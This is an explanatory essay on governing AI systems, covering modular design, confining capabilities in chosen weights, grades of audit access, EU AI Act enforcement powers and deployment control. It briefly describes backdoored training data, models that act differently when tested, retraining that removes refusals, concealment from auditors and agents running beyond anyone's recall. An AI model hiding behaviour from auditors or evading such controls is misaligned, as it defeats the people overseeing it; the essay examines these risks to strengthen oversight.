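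An auditor could use the same method to investigate why an agent refused a claim. Suppose she finds a pattern that becomes active when a message contains spelling mistakes. This alone doesn't show that the mistakes affected the decision, because a model has to recognise misspelled words to read them. She could suppress the pattern and run the same claim again. If the agent now pays, but still refuses when she suppresses unrelated patterns instead, she has fairly good evidence that spelling affected the decision. She would still have to repeat the test on many claims, since one pattern may serve several purposes and suppressing it could disturb other parts of the calculation.

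Internal signals can also be useful when nobody can interpret them. Ruddell cites Gnosis, a 2025 method by Ghasemabadi and Niu that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished writing it. A shop could use an estimate like this at its payment gate to send doubtful refunds to a clerk. The clerk could then inspect the lamp without knowing why the model was likely to be wrong.

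## Does building a system from separate parts make it easier to govern?

An auditor who can't understand an AI system as a whole may still be able to check it part by part. This works only if the system is modular, meaning that the elements within each part interact strongly, while the parts interact only weakly with each other, through known interfaces. An interface is the fixed form in which one part passes something to another. In the refund system, for example, a refund request always names an order and an amount.

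### Counting the connections

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, called a system nearly decomposable if its parts behave almost independently in the short run and depend on one another only in aggregate in the long run. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, an engineer can ignore the other rooms. To predict it over a day, she needs the average temperature of each room, but not the temperature of every cubicle.

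This structure greatly reduces the work of checking. Suppose the refund system has 12 components, and any of them can affect any other. An auditor then has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs to examine. If the designers group the components into four modules of three, each module has 3 internal pairs, for a total of 12. There are at most 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 interfaces between the modules, so the auditor has at most 18 connections to examine instead of 66. The saving grows with size. With 120 components in modules of three, the number falls from 7,140 to at most 900.

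The count is accurate only if the diagram shows every connection. Two modules that write to the same customer database can affect each other even if no interface joins them. The count also covers only pairs. Twelve components form 220 groups of three, and an auditor who checks pairs may miss a fault that occurs only when three components interact.

David Parnas, a software engineer, asked where designers should draw the boundaries between modules. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an alphabetical index. In the first version, each module handled one step of the work, from reading the text to printing the result. Most of these modules relied on the way the program stored lines of text in memory, so changing the storage meant changing all of those modules. In the second version, each module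 hid a decision that was likely to change, and the rest of the program could use the module only through its interface. Changing the storage affected one module. Parnas called this information hiding.

Dividing a system well lets an outside authority isolate, replace, roll back or audit one part on its own. A shop could switch off a faulty voucher module, for example, and keep paying refunds. Information hiding limits which details of a module other modules can depend on, but an auditor can still be allowed to read those details.

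### A program that consults the model

The scaffold is the easiest place to introduce modules because it is ordinary software. In the refund agent described so far, the model chooses the next step. The shop could instead write a program that always takes the same steps and calls the model only where it needs a judgement. The program would look up the order, have the model judge only whether the photograph shows a breakage, check the delivery date, and then pay the refund or pass the claim to a clerk.

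The shop could then test that one answer on 500 old photographs for which it knows the truth, try a new model on the same photographs, and return to the old model if the results got worse. But the program can handle only the situations its programmers expected. If a customer writes that her lamp arrived intact but in the wrong colour, an agent might work out what to do, whereas the program has to send her to a clerk.

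*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026), an unreviewed paper by an independent researcher, distinguishes supervised from governed execution. In supervised execution, the system reaches a result, and a review or policy check then decides whether it is acceptable. In governed execution, the system cannot continue unless it passes the check. Seck points out that supervision can fail because someone forgot to cover one of the paths the system can take. Governed execution has the same weakness if the system can act outside the program that enforces the conditions.

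His own system, Cognitive Core, divides a decision into nine kinds of step, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules and challenging a draft conclusion. A language model carries out each step and must give its output in a fixed format. In one mode, the sequence of steps is fixed. In another, a model chooses the next step, but the program overrides it at important points. Every draft decision is challenged, and one that survives always goes to a step that sets the level of review. A case may proceed, proceed with occasional sampling, wait for a reviewer or stop. The program can raise the level of review but never lower it.

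Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 appeals by patients whose insurers had refused to authorise a treatment, and compared it with two common ways of prompting a language model to reason in steps. He reports that Cognitive Core decided 10 cases correctly and the other two methods 6 and 5, but his case-by-case results add up to 9, 5 and 4. Both of Cognitive Core's errors went to a reviewer before they could take effect, while the other methods' errors would have taken effect without review. Seck uses "governability" to mean how reliably a system flags its own mistakes, which is much narrower than an outside authority's power to intervene.

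The comparison makes Seck's design look better than it should, because the two rival systems had no way to refer a case to anyone, so all their errors were bound to pass unnoticed. According to the case-by-case results, Cognitive Core held 7 of the 11 cases for a person to review. Choosing seven cases at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time. A language model also sets the level of review, so the program enforces a judgement that still comes from weights nobody can easily read. Seck says that 11 cases in one field are too few to generalise from.

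One failure in the test is a better argument for separate steps. In a long plan, one of the rival systems correctly concluded that a patient didn't meet the insurer's criteria, then approved the treatment anyway. If the plan and the decision were separate outputs in a fixed format, a few lines of code could compare them and stop the case if they conflicted.

### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed modularity on a larger scale in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could consist of many services instead of one agent with long-term goals. Each service would perform a defined task with limited time and resources, then deliver its result. A translation service, for example, only has to translate a text and has no goal that depends on what the reader does with it. Drexler thought a growing collection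 of such services, including some that help develop new ones, could provide the same general abilities as a single agent.

Critics object that a combination of bounded services can act as one agent. Suppose the shop wants to spend less on refunds and connects four services. One proposes changes to the claims procedure, another writes the messages to customers, a third sends them, and a fourth measures the monthly cost and reports it to the first. After a few months, the system asks every customer for a third photograph, because many customers abandon their claims when asked for one. Each service does its job correctly and would pass its own audit, but together they discourage honest customers from claiming as persistently as an agent with that goal would.

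Drexler claimed only that general abilities don't require such a combination, not that nobody could build one. The objection seems right about the shop's system, but the division still makes that system easier to govern. The system improves its tactics only while the cost figures reach the planning service. The shop can cut that connection, or require a manager's approval for every change to the procedure. A single model that did all four jobs would have no such connection to cut.

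An auditor would still have to test the services together as well as separately. Seck cites a study in which Gu and colleagues examined 3,600 medical cases in six systems of cooperating agents. The agents suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24 to 38% of cases, depending on the data set. An auditor who tested only the agent with the correct opinion would have found nothing wrong.

### Confining a capability to chosen weights

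A model inside one of these modules may still have abilities that its operator doesn't want. The refund agent has no use for virology, but a general model has probably learned some. Removing that knowledge is difficult because nobody knows exactly where the model stores it. *LACUNA* (2026) describes this as an obstacle even to testing removal methods. It therefore trains invented personal data into preselected weights, to check whether a method finds the right ones.

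A model appears to represent more concepts than it has neurons, a phenomenon called superposition, so one weight can serve several purposes. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues that, as a result, editing only the weights that seem to belong to one task still disturbs other tasks.

The alternative is to decide where the knowledge will go before training starts. Ordinary training computes a gradient after each batch of text, which indicates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's predictions, and then adjusts all the weights slightly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments depending on the text. In the simplest form of the idea, a text z changes weight i by

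Δθᵢ = −η · mᵢ(z) · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient, η is the step size, and mᵢ(z) is either 1 or 0. For an article on virology, mᵢ(z) is 1 only for a small group of weights reserved for that subject. After training, the provider can set the reserved weights to zero, and in principle the virology goes with them.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing just 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They measured loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Deleting the reserved region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially damaged the whole model. A short period of further training repaired most of this damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would return easily. Its loss was still 0.18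 above the original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text, so the method had separated the virology knowledge, though far from completely.

A provider could also leave virology out of the training data, but it would have to find every relevant passage, and it would have to train a second model if it wanted to offer virology to some customers. Gradient routing tolerates missing labels better because, once the reserved weights have become useful for virology, unlabelled virology texts also tend to change those weights more than the others. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

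In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with an improved method called selective gradient masking. Texts labelled as covering the unwanted subject change only the reserved weights. When a text is clearly about something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled texts can change any of the weights. The researchers trained small models on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject and leaving 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. In one run, the rest of the network learned only about as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% of that number.

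In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, removed its knowledge of biology, and then tried to reteach it the subject. The model took 350 training steps to reach the level of an ordinary model, as did a model that had never seen the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model whose knowledge of biology had been suppressed after training by a standard method took only 50 steps.

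Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to the layers of a network and leaves a large shared core for everything else. They trained a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The provider can switch on any combination of the four modules, so a single training run produces 16 versions. The provider could give a vetted laboratory the version with virology and the refund shop the version with none.

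An ability can be removed only partly. Roland and colleagues measure performance as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to get the same result, so 1 means no loss and 0 means no ability. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on the core topics and 0.95 on the other topics meant to be kept. One topic meant to be removed still scored 0.61, presumably because children's stories on any subject share most of their grammar and vocabulary. Filtering that topic out of the training data gave a similar score, 0.65. With the four real subjects and only half of the data labelled, GRAM reduced the unwanted abilities to 0.60, while filtering reduced them only to 0.85.

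The researchers trained models of up to 5 billion weights and found that removal worked better in larger models, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is a serious gap because nearly every model that companies deploy has gone through that training. A simpler method, which trains a small add-on set of weights for each subject after the main training, did about as well as GRAM in most tests, but GRAM did better when several modules were on at once and when labels were missing.

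None of these methods stops a user from supplying the missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect a model that lacks biology knowledge to remain vulnerable to someone who puts the relevant facts into its input. An agent with a web browser could also look them up. A provider that removes a subject from the weights would still need to control what the scaffold lets the model read.

### Why an expert is not a module

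Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Despite the name, the experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model don't each specialize in a subject such as medicine or law, so a provider couldn't remove the model's medical knowledge by removing one expert.

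Training does little to make experts specialize by subject. The router picks experts separately for each token, and an additional training target pushes it to use all of them about equally. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and the router picks 8 for every token. If it picked at random, the chance that a particular expert went unused in a 100-token passage would be (1 − 8/128)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Real routers don't pick at random, but a single medical paragraph can still involve most of the experts in a layer.

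Studies of trained models mostly confirm this. *OLMoE* (2024) found that Mixtral, an open-weight model, used its experts at close to equal rates for every subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports a similar pattern and suggests that each expert handles many small, unrelated topics. The title of *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) refers to a "standing committee" of experts that the router uses whatever the subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It found experts that lean towards a particular subject in every layer it examined, but these experts also contained neurons specialised in other subjects. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that we shouldn't expect routing to follow human categories unless training explicitly requires it.

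Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) added such a requirement in *EMO*. During training, their model must route all of a document's tokens to experts from the same limited pool. A document usually has one subject, so groups of experts come to specialise in subjects without anyone labelling the texts. The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and tested the model on that subject. With a quarter of the experts, their model scored about 1 percentage point lower than with all of them, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost 10 points. With an eighth, the losses were 3 and 15 points.

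This shows that a small group of experts is enough for mathematics, but other experts may also be able to do it. A provider that wanted to withhold mathematics would have to delete that group and test what the remaining experts could do, so that experiment matters more for governance.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixture-of-experts model whose parts can be withdrawn. Each owner of a private data set trains one expert on its own computers, next to a frozen copy of a public model, and shares only the finished expert. The frozen model serves as a common interface because every expert is trained to work with it. In a test with four experts, a version without this coordinated training averaged 38.8 across 24 tasks, compared with 46.7 for the standard method. The final model combines a public expert with seven others and has 37 billion weights. The "private" data sets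 were stand-ins that the researchers assembled themselves.

If a newspaper withdraws its articles, the operator deletes the newspaper's expert, and no remaining expert has learned from those articles. This guarantees that the model no longer uses the data, but the model may keep the abilities the expert had. On a test of news writing, the public model alone scored 76.0 and the full model 80.7, so deleting the news expert could remove only a little of the skill. In mathematics, the scores were 8.2 and 48.5, so deleting the mathematics expert would probably make a much larger difference. A court that orders a company to stop using someone's data could rely on this design, but a regulator worried about a dangerous ability couldn't, because the model might have learned the same ability from public text.

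### What separation costs

Reported losses in performance are fairly small when the separation is inside the network.

| Work | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | 0.7 billion weights | About 1% higher loss on ordinary text, after repair |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 5 to 6% more computation for the same general performance |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Up to 10% more active weights in the affected layers, with general performance close to an ordinary model's |
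| Wang, Bhagia and Min | 14 billion | Average of 38.9 on five groups of tests, against 39.8 for an ordinary mixture of experts |
| Shi and colleagues | 37 billion | Average of 47.8, against 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together (four-expert test) |

The result of the FlexOlmo comparison depends on how much computation the jointly trained model uses. The one that scored 51.5 used twice as much computation as the modular one. With equal computation, and therefore only half the data, a jointly trained model scored 46.3, slightly below the modular one. A company that is free to pool its data and can pay for the extra computation would still get a better model by training everything together.

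CaMeL's effect on groups of agents showed that separation in the scaffold can have greater drawbacks, but not every modular scaffold has to plan before it sees the data, as CaMeL does. Nobody has yet reported a comparable experiment on a frontier model with removable modules.

### When the boundaries don't hold

A module is useful to an outside authority only if its boundary matches something the authority wants to control. Biology is a difficult case because much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also needed to make a biological weapon. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a wanted and an unwanted ability overlap this much, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. The provider could put all of virology into one module, but then it would have to choose between denying vaccine researchers a useful tool and giving them the dangerous knowledge too.

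Even a well-placed boundary can fail when somebody replaces a part. Suppose the shop's photo module scores damage from 0 to 100, and the program pays if the score is above 70. A new version of the module ranks photographs more accurately, but gives a typical broken lamp 65 where the old version gave 80. The module still outputs a number from 0 to 100, so the interface hasn't changed, and the new version would do better when tested alone. Yet the program now refuses most honest customers. The shop can restore the old version in minutes, but it still has to find the people it wrongly refused. To catch the problem beforehand, it would have to run old claims through the whole chain after every change, so the modules would save less work than they were supposed to.

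Developers also have a good reason to remove the boundaries. If the photo module reports only "broken" or "not broken", the rest of the system can't distinguish a cracked base from a shattered shade, a difference it may need to decide how much to refund. End-to-end training, which trains all the parts together on the final result, lets the system keep whatever details improve that result. Speech recognition, for example, moved from separate models of sounds, pronunciation and word order towards single networks that turn a recording into text.

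The shop might compromise by keeping its modules but training them jointly on past refund decisions. This could leave the interfaces nominally the same while changing what passes through them. The damage score might then reflect anything in a photograph that helped predict past refunds, such as expensive furniture in the background. An auditor would still see a number labelled "damage", but she would have to test whether it still measured damage.

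## What access does an outside authority need?

Access to inspect lets an outside authority find out what a system does and how. For example, an auditor can't check whether a module's "damage" score still measures damage unless she can run the module on her own photographs. Access to intervene lets the authority change or stop the system.

Someone can be able to stop an AI system without being able to inspect it, or the reverse. A shop that rents a model to handle refunds can switch off its agent in seconds but can't read the model's weights. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can study every weight, but she can't stop anyone else's copy.

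### Four grades of inspection

The peer-reviewed conference paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box" access.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. She can prove that a fault exists by finding one bad answer, but she can't rule out faults however many good answers she gets. Suppose somebody has tampered with the refund agent's training data so that the agent pays any claim containing a certain sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years. She also can't test the parts separately, so if the agent refuses a request, she can't tell whether the model or a filter refused it. And a provider that knows her test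 questions can train the model to answer those correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as the probabilities from which the model draws the next token. These can greatly reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. Suppose a single draw determines whether a customer gets a refund or is referred to a clerk. A well-spelled complaint has a 70% chance of a refund, and the same complaint with spelling mistakes has a 68% chance. An auditor who sees only the outcomes would have to send each version about 8,400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If she can read the probabilities, she needs to send each version only once. She would still not know why the model treats them differently, or whether it does so with other complaints.

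With white-box access, an auditor can see all of a model's weights and internal calculations, and can retrain it. She can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. The failures she finds can matter even for models that the public can only query. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used open-weight models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were leading models at the time.

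Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but retraining on a few new examples can almost entirely undo this. An auditor can retrain a copy to learn what the model might do for someone who stole it. She can't learn from the weights what filters surround the model in use, or what the provider knew when it released the model.

An outside auditor needs outside-the-box access, which means documents, source code, training data, internal test results and deployment details. Researchers who examined widely used training data found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. With internal test results, an auditor can see what the provider has already checked and look elsewhere. But documents can be inaccurate, so the auditor may also need logs and interviews with staff to check them.

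Black-box access still has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides direct evidence about the particular system, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That seems too strong, since the provider may change the system after the audit, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

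### Records an auditor can use

Full access is of little use if nobody has kept the necessary records, such as the prompt behind each refund.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system to be assessed independently against standards throughout its life. This is broader than being able to reconstruct individual decisions, because it also covers how people developed and tested the system. Auditability requires documentation, logs, information about the model, and data traceable to its origin. It also requires a standard set in advance. Even an auditor who knows everything about an AI agent that handles refunds can't say whether it passes until someone has decided what counts as fair treatment. The system doesn't have to be transparent or explainable, though both help.

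These conditions depend mostly on the company's habits. Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. A company's own auditors can find faults before release, but outsiders don't regard them as independent and rarely see their results. External auditors are more credible, but some of the harm may already have happened if they arrive after release.

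Verma and colleagues also quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". This can help, because a company that expects an audit keeps better logs. It can also mislead, because the company and the auditor may both concentrate on whatever is easiest to record. The shop could log every refund amount perfectly but not record which customers gave up halfway through a claim.

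### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company that made it. She may examine the public product while a riskier model runs inside the company. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool the week after she leaves. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The public service may be well protected while the weights are stored on a poorly guarded server, and a thief who took them could run the model without any safeguards.

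They propose four levels of assurance for companies that develop the most capable closed-weight models. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical access and duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, output probabilities and a few internal documents, for weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
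| 2 | Partial internals, decision records and staff interviews, for months | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full weights, continuous monitoring and any part of the company, for years | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, continuously | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

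Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all such developers and, soon, level 2 for those closest to the frontier. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and said levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. Practice was far behind in December 2025, when most outside evaluators could only query models, as ordinary users can. Brundage and colleagues say that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, conducted one of the first audits to reach even level 1 when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

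Some of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that could sell or conduct such audits, which gives them an interest in the demand for audits. The argument about partial audits doesn't depend on that interest, and the paper acknowledges auditors' failures elsewhere, citing Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

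Even the fourth level gives only a right to inspect. An auditor who discovers a hidden training run can report it, and she can draw conclusions if the company refuses to show her something. To stop the run, she needs the company's agreement or an order from an authority with the power to stop it.

### The case for moving judgement outside

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that no improvement to the present arrangements will be enough. His preprint doesn't report any experiments. Its argument runs as follows:

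- Governing requires a party distinct from the one it governs. A football team can't referee its own match.
- Serious oversight has to reach the inside of an AI system, and at present only the provider has that access.
- Present arrangements are therefore a form of self-government. Even regulators depend on what providers choose to report.
- The judgement about what a system may do must sit outside the provider, but connect to the system while it runs, because occasional audits are too slow for a machine.

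One proposal is a layer between the AI system and its users. It would receive each prompt before the system does, and each response or action before it takes effect. It would apply public rules under the oversight of someone other than the system's operator, and outsiders could inspect its decisions.

The football comparison fits a company better than a machine. Sawaf treats the provider and its model as one actor, but when a provider retrains a model or limits its tools, people are governing software. A provider judges itself when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release. Sawaf's best examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which each company sets the danger thresholds, runs the tests and makes the decision.

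He also worries that if a model checks its own answers, one fault may corrupt both the answer and the check. He accepts that self-evaluation can work when the evaluator's failures are independent of the system's. The shop's spending limit meets that condition whoever runs it, because it is separate code. A check can therefore be independent of the model without being independent of the company, and an outside authority may need both kinds of independence.

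Sawaf's claim about access describes current practice fairly well but is less accurate about the law. He writes that the EU's AI Act reaches systems through providers' reports. The Act also lets the European Commission request access to the model itself, and the Commission can now fine a provider that refuses. The Commission still depends on the provider to grant access, but the FDA also depends on drug companies to hand over their trial data, and Sawaf presents the FDA as an example of outside governance that works.

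Sawaf accepts that internal controls reduce harm, and says that training a model on written principles measurably reduces harmful output. But he argues that even a perfect internal control can't provide independent proof that it works. This seems right, and it matters more to a regulator deciding whether to trust the company than to a customer whom the control has protected. Sawaf gives no credit for partial success, because he requires a framework to handle every threat, from a misled user to an AI agent acting without authorisation. He claims that combinations of frameworks fail too, but he tests only one type at a time, so he doesn't show that several partial measures couldn't together cover the full range of threats.

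The proposed layer also doesn't provide the deep access that the argument requires. It combines black-box inspection with the power to block, and it covers only what passes between the system and its users. It is a gate with much the same limits as the one on the shop's payments, though a different organisation runs it. Sawaf leaves the technical design to a later paper and excludes models that people run locally.

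#### Who could do the judging

Outsiders may not have the skill to judge these systems. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing, because they say most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. A live judgement layer would be more demanding than a yearly audit, because its operators would have to turn public rules into decisions within seconds, for every kind of task. Sawaf doesn't say who would operate it and leaves that question until after people have accepted the principle.

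But regulators can overcome a lack of skill. A regulator can hire specialists for a single investigation, and it can notice that a company skipped its own tests without knowing how to build a model. Auditors are also more likely to gain experience with model internals if someone lets them practise.

#### Keeping the weights safe

Deep access also creates a security risk, because the weights could leak. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can do nearly all white-box tests without taking a copy of the weights. The provider can run the auditors' analyses on its own servers and return only the results, or it can invite auditors to work on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. The provider has to design the interface carefully, because certain combinations of internal numbers could let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues think the remaining risk could be similar to the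 risk from employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

The evidence that this works is limited. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware to hide the model from the evaluator and the tests from the company. So far, they have used it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use. Sawaf's layer wouldn't need the weights, but it would be an attractive target for attackers because it would handle users' private messages to many AI systems.

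### What outsiders can do now

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, independent testing and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

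These requests concerned models, and a model provider that doesn't respond to a request under Article 91 faces a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Their title, "Simple request for information", could suggest otherwise because under the Act's separate rules on AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, according to Mondaq. A request is not a finding of guilt. In October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

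*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to test a model itself when the documents aren't sufficient to judge compliance or when it is investigating risks on a European scale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far this access can go. It can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the provider's employees have. Evaluators may also inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare the model for their tests.

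On paper, the Commission can obtain all four grades of inspection. It can appoint outside experts to carry them out, and must consider whether those experts have had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. But it first used its new powers to send written questions, and it will need enough skilled people to use any deeper access.

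Modifying a model's state during a test doesn't change the service that customers use. To change that service, the Commission can use Article 93, which lets it require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who mentioned recalls in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. The Commission's power to intervene is legal rather than technical, because the provider has to carry out these orders.

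Elsewhere, outsiders have weaker rights or none yet. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed later that month, provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary.

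| Arrangement | Access to inspect | Access to intervene | Legal force at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Documents and written answers | None | Binding |
| Article 92 | Up to full weights and employee-level access | Only within a test | Binding |
| Article 93 | None by itself | Orders to the provider, up to recall | Binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits | None from an audit alone | Audits start in 2028 |
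| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to | None by right | Voluntary |
| White House accord | External auditor | None by right | Voluntary |

Embedded evaluators could still learn more than a regulator does from written answers. Someone who works inside a company for months can ask why a team postponed a test, and can notice a model that no document mentions. How much this helps the public depends on the terms of the evaluator's access. If she finds a serious fault the day before a release, she can warn the company, but she can warn a regulator only if her contract allows it. The company can also end the arrangement if it doesn't like what she finds.

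## How does deployment decide who can stop or change a system?

When the European Commission orders a provider to recall a model, the provider can recall only the copies it still controls, and how many it controls depends on how people deploy the model. The same weights could serve the public from the provider's own computers, handle a shop's refunds, do research inside the provider, sit on thousands of strangers' machines, or run an agent that pays its own bills. The table compares these five cases. Tracing a system means finding out where it is running and what it has done, and recalling it means taking it back from everyone who has it.

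| Form of deployment | Who can stop it | Who can update it | Who can trace it | Can anyone recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served by its provider | Provider, for everyone | Provider, for everyone at once | Provider | Yes, completely |
| Built into a deployer's product | Deployer for its own product, provider for all products | Provider changes the model, deployer the scaffold | Each has part of the records | Yes, by the provider |
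| Used only inside the developer | Developer | Developer, often continuously | Developer | Yes, if the developer finds every copy |
| Released as open weights | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own copy | Nobody completely | No |
| Agent with its own money on many servers | Each hosting company, for its own servers | Whoever has the passwords, possibly nobody | Hosting and payment companies, in part | Only if every host finds its copy |

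### On the provider's servers

Most people use large models over the internet, and the models run on the provider's computers. Unless somebody steals the weights, the provider can stop a model for everyone by refusing to run it, and can correct it for all users at once. The provider can also trace misuse fairly well, because requests come from accounts and it can log them.

This control is complete but can be crude. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), an unreviewed, single-author paper, describes what happened when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. An American shop whose refund agent ran on Fable would have lost the agent too, although the order wasn't aimed at American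 users. When the restriction ended, Fable returned worldwide, while Mythos returned at first only to approved organisations in the US. Like CompuServe in 1995, Anthropic could easily switch off the whole service but lacked the information to switch it off only for the users it needed to block.

### In a product that someone else sells

A shop that rents a model for its refund agent can stop the agent by disconnecting it. The model's provider can also stop it by closing the shop's account or withdrawing the model. But only the provider can change the model, and it can do so without the shop changing anything.

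Suppose the agent approves 70% of claims on Monday and 80% on Tuesday. The shop can see from its claims and tool calls that something changed, but the provider has the record of what it changed, so neither can explain the extra refunds without the other's records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, an opinion piece for company boards, argues that a business should regard such a dependency as "not yet controlled" unless the business gets notice of changes, can test them before they affect customers, and can quickly return to the earlier version.

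A deployer can get some of this control through version pinning, which means keeping one fixed version of the model until it chooses to switch. Before switching, the shop could run last month's claims through the new version and compare the results. Pinning works only while the provider keeps the old version available, so the shop also needs an exit plan, even if that just means sending every claim to a clerk.

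CLS Blue Sky Blog proposes that within one business day of a significant change or incident, managers should be able to show what changed, who was affected, and which controls worked or failed. Most companies would find that deadline demanding, but it is loose for a fast system, since a refund agent can approve ten thousand claims in a night.

Managing the provider of a rented model may differ from managing other suppliers. According to the piece, ordinary supplier reviews assume the buyer decides when to install an update and can reproduce a failure on its own equipment, but a company renting a model may be able to do neither. Bargaining power probably matters as well. Apple, which announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's, can negotiate over notice and access to logs, while a shop usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

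### Inside the company that made it

A developer has the strongest technical control over a model that it uses only internally, because it owns the weights, the scaffold and the computers. Outside authorities have much less control, since they may not know that the model exists.

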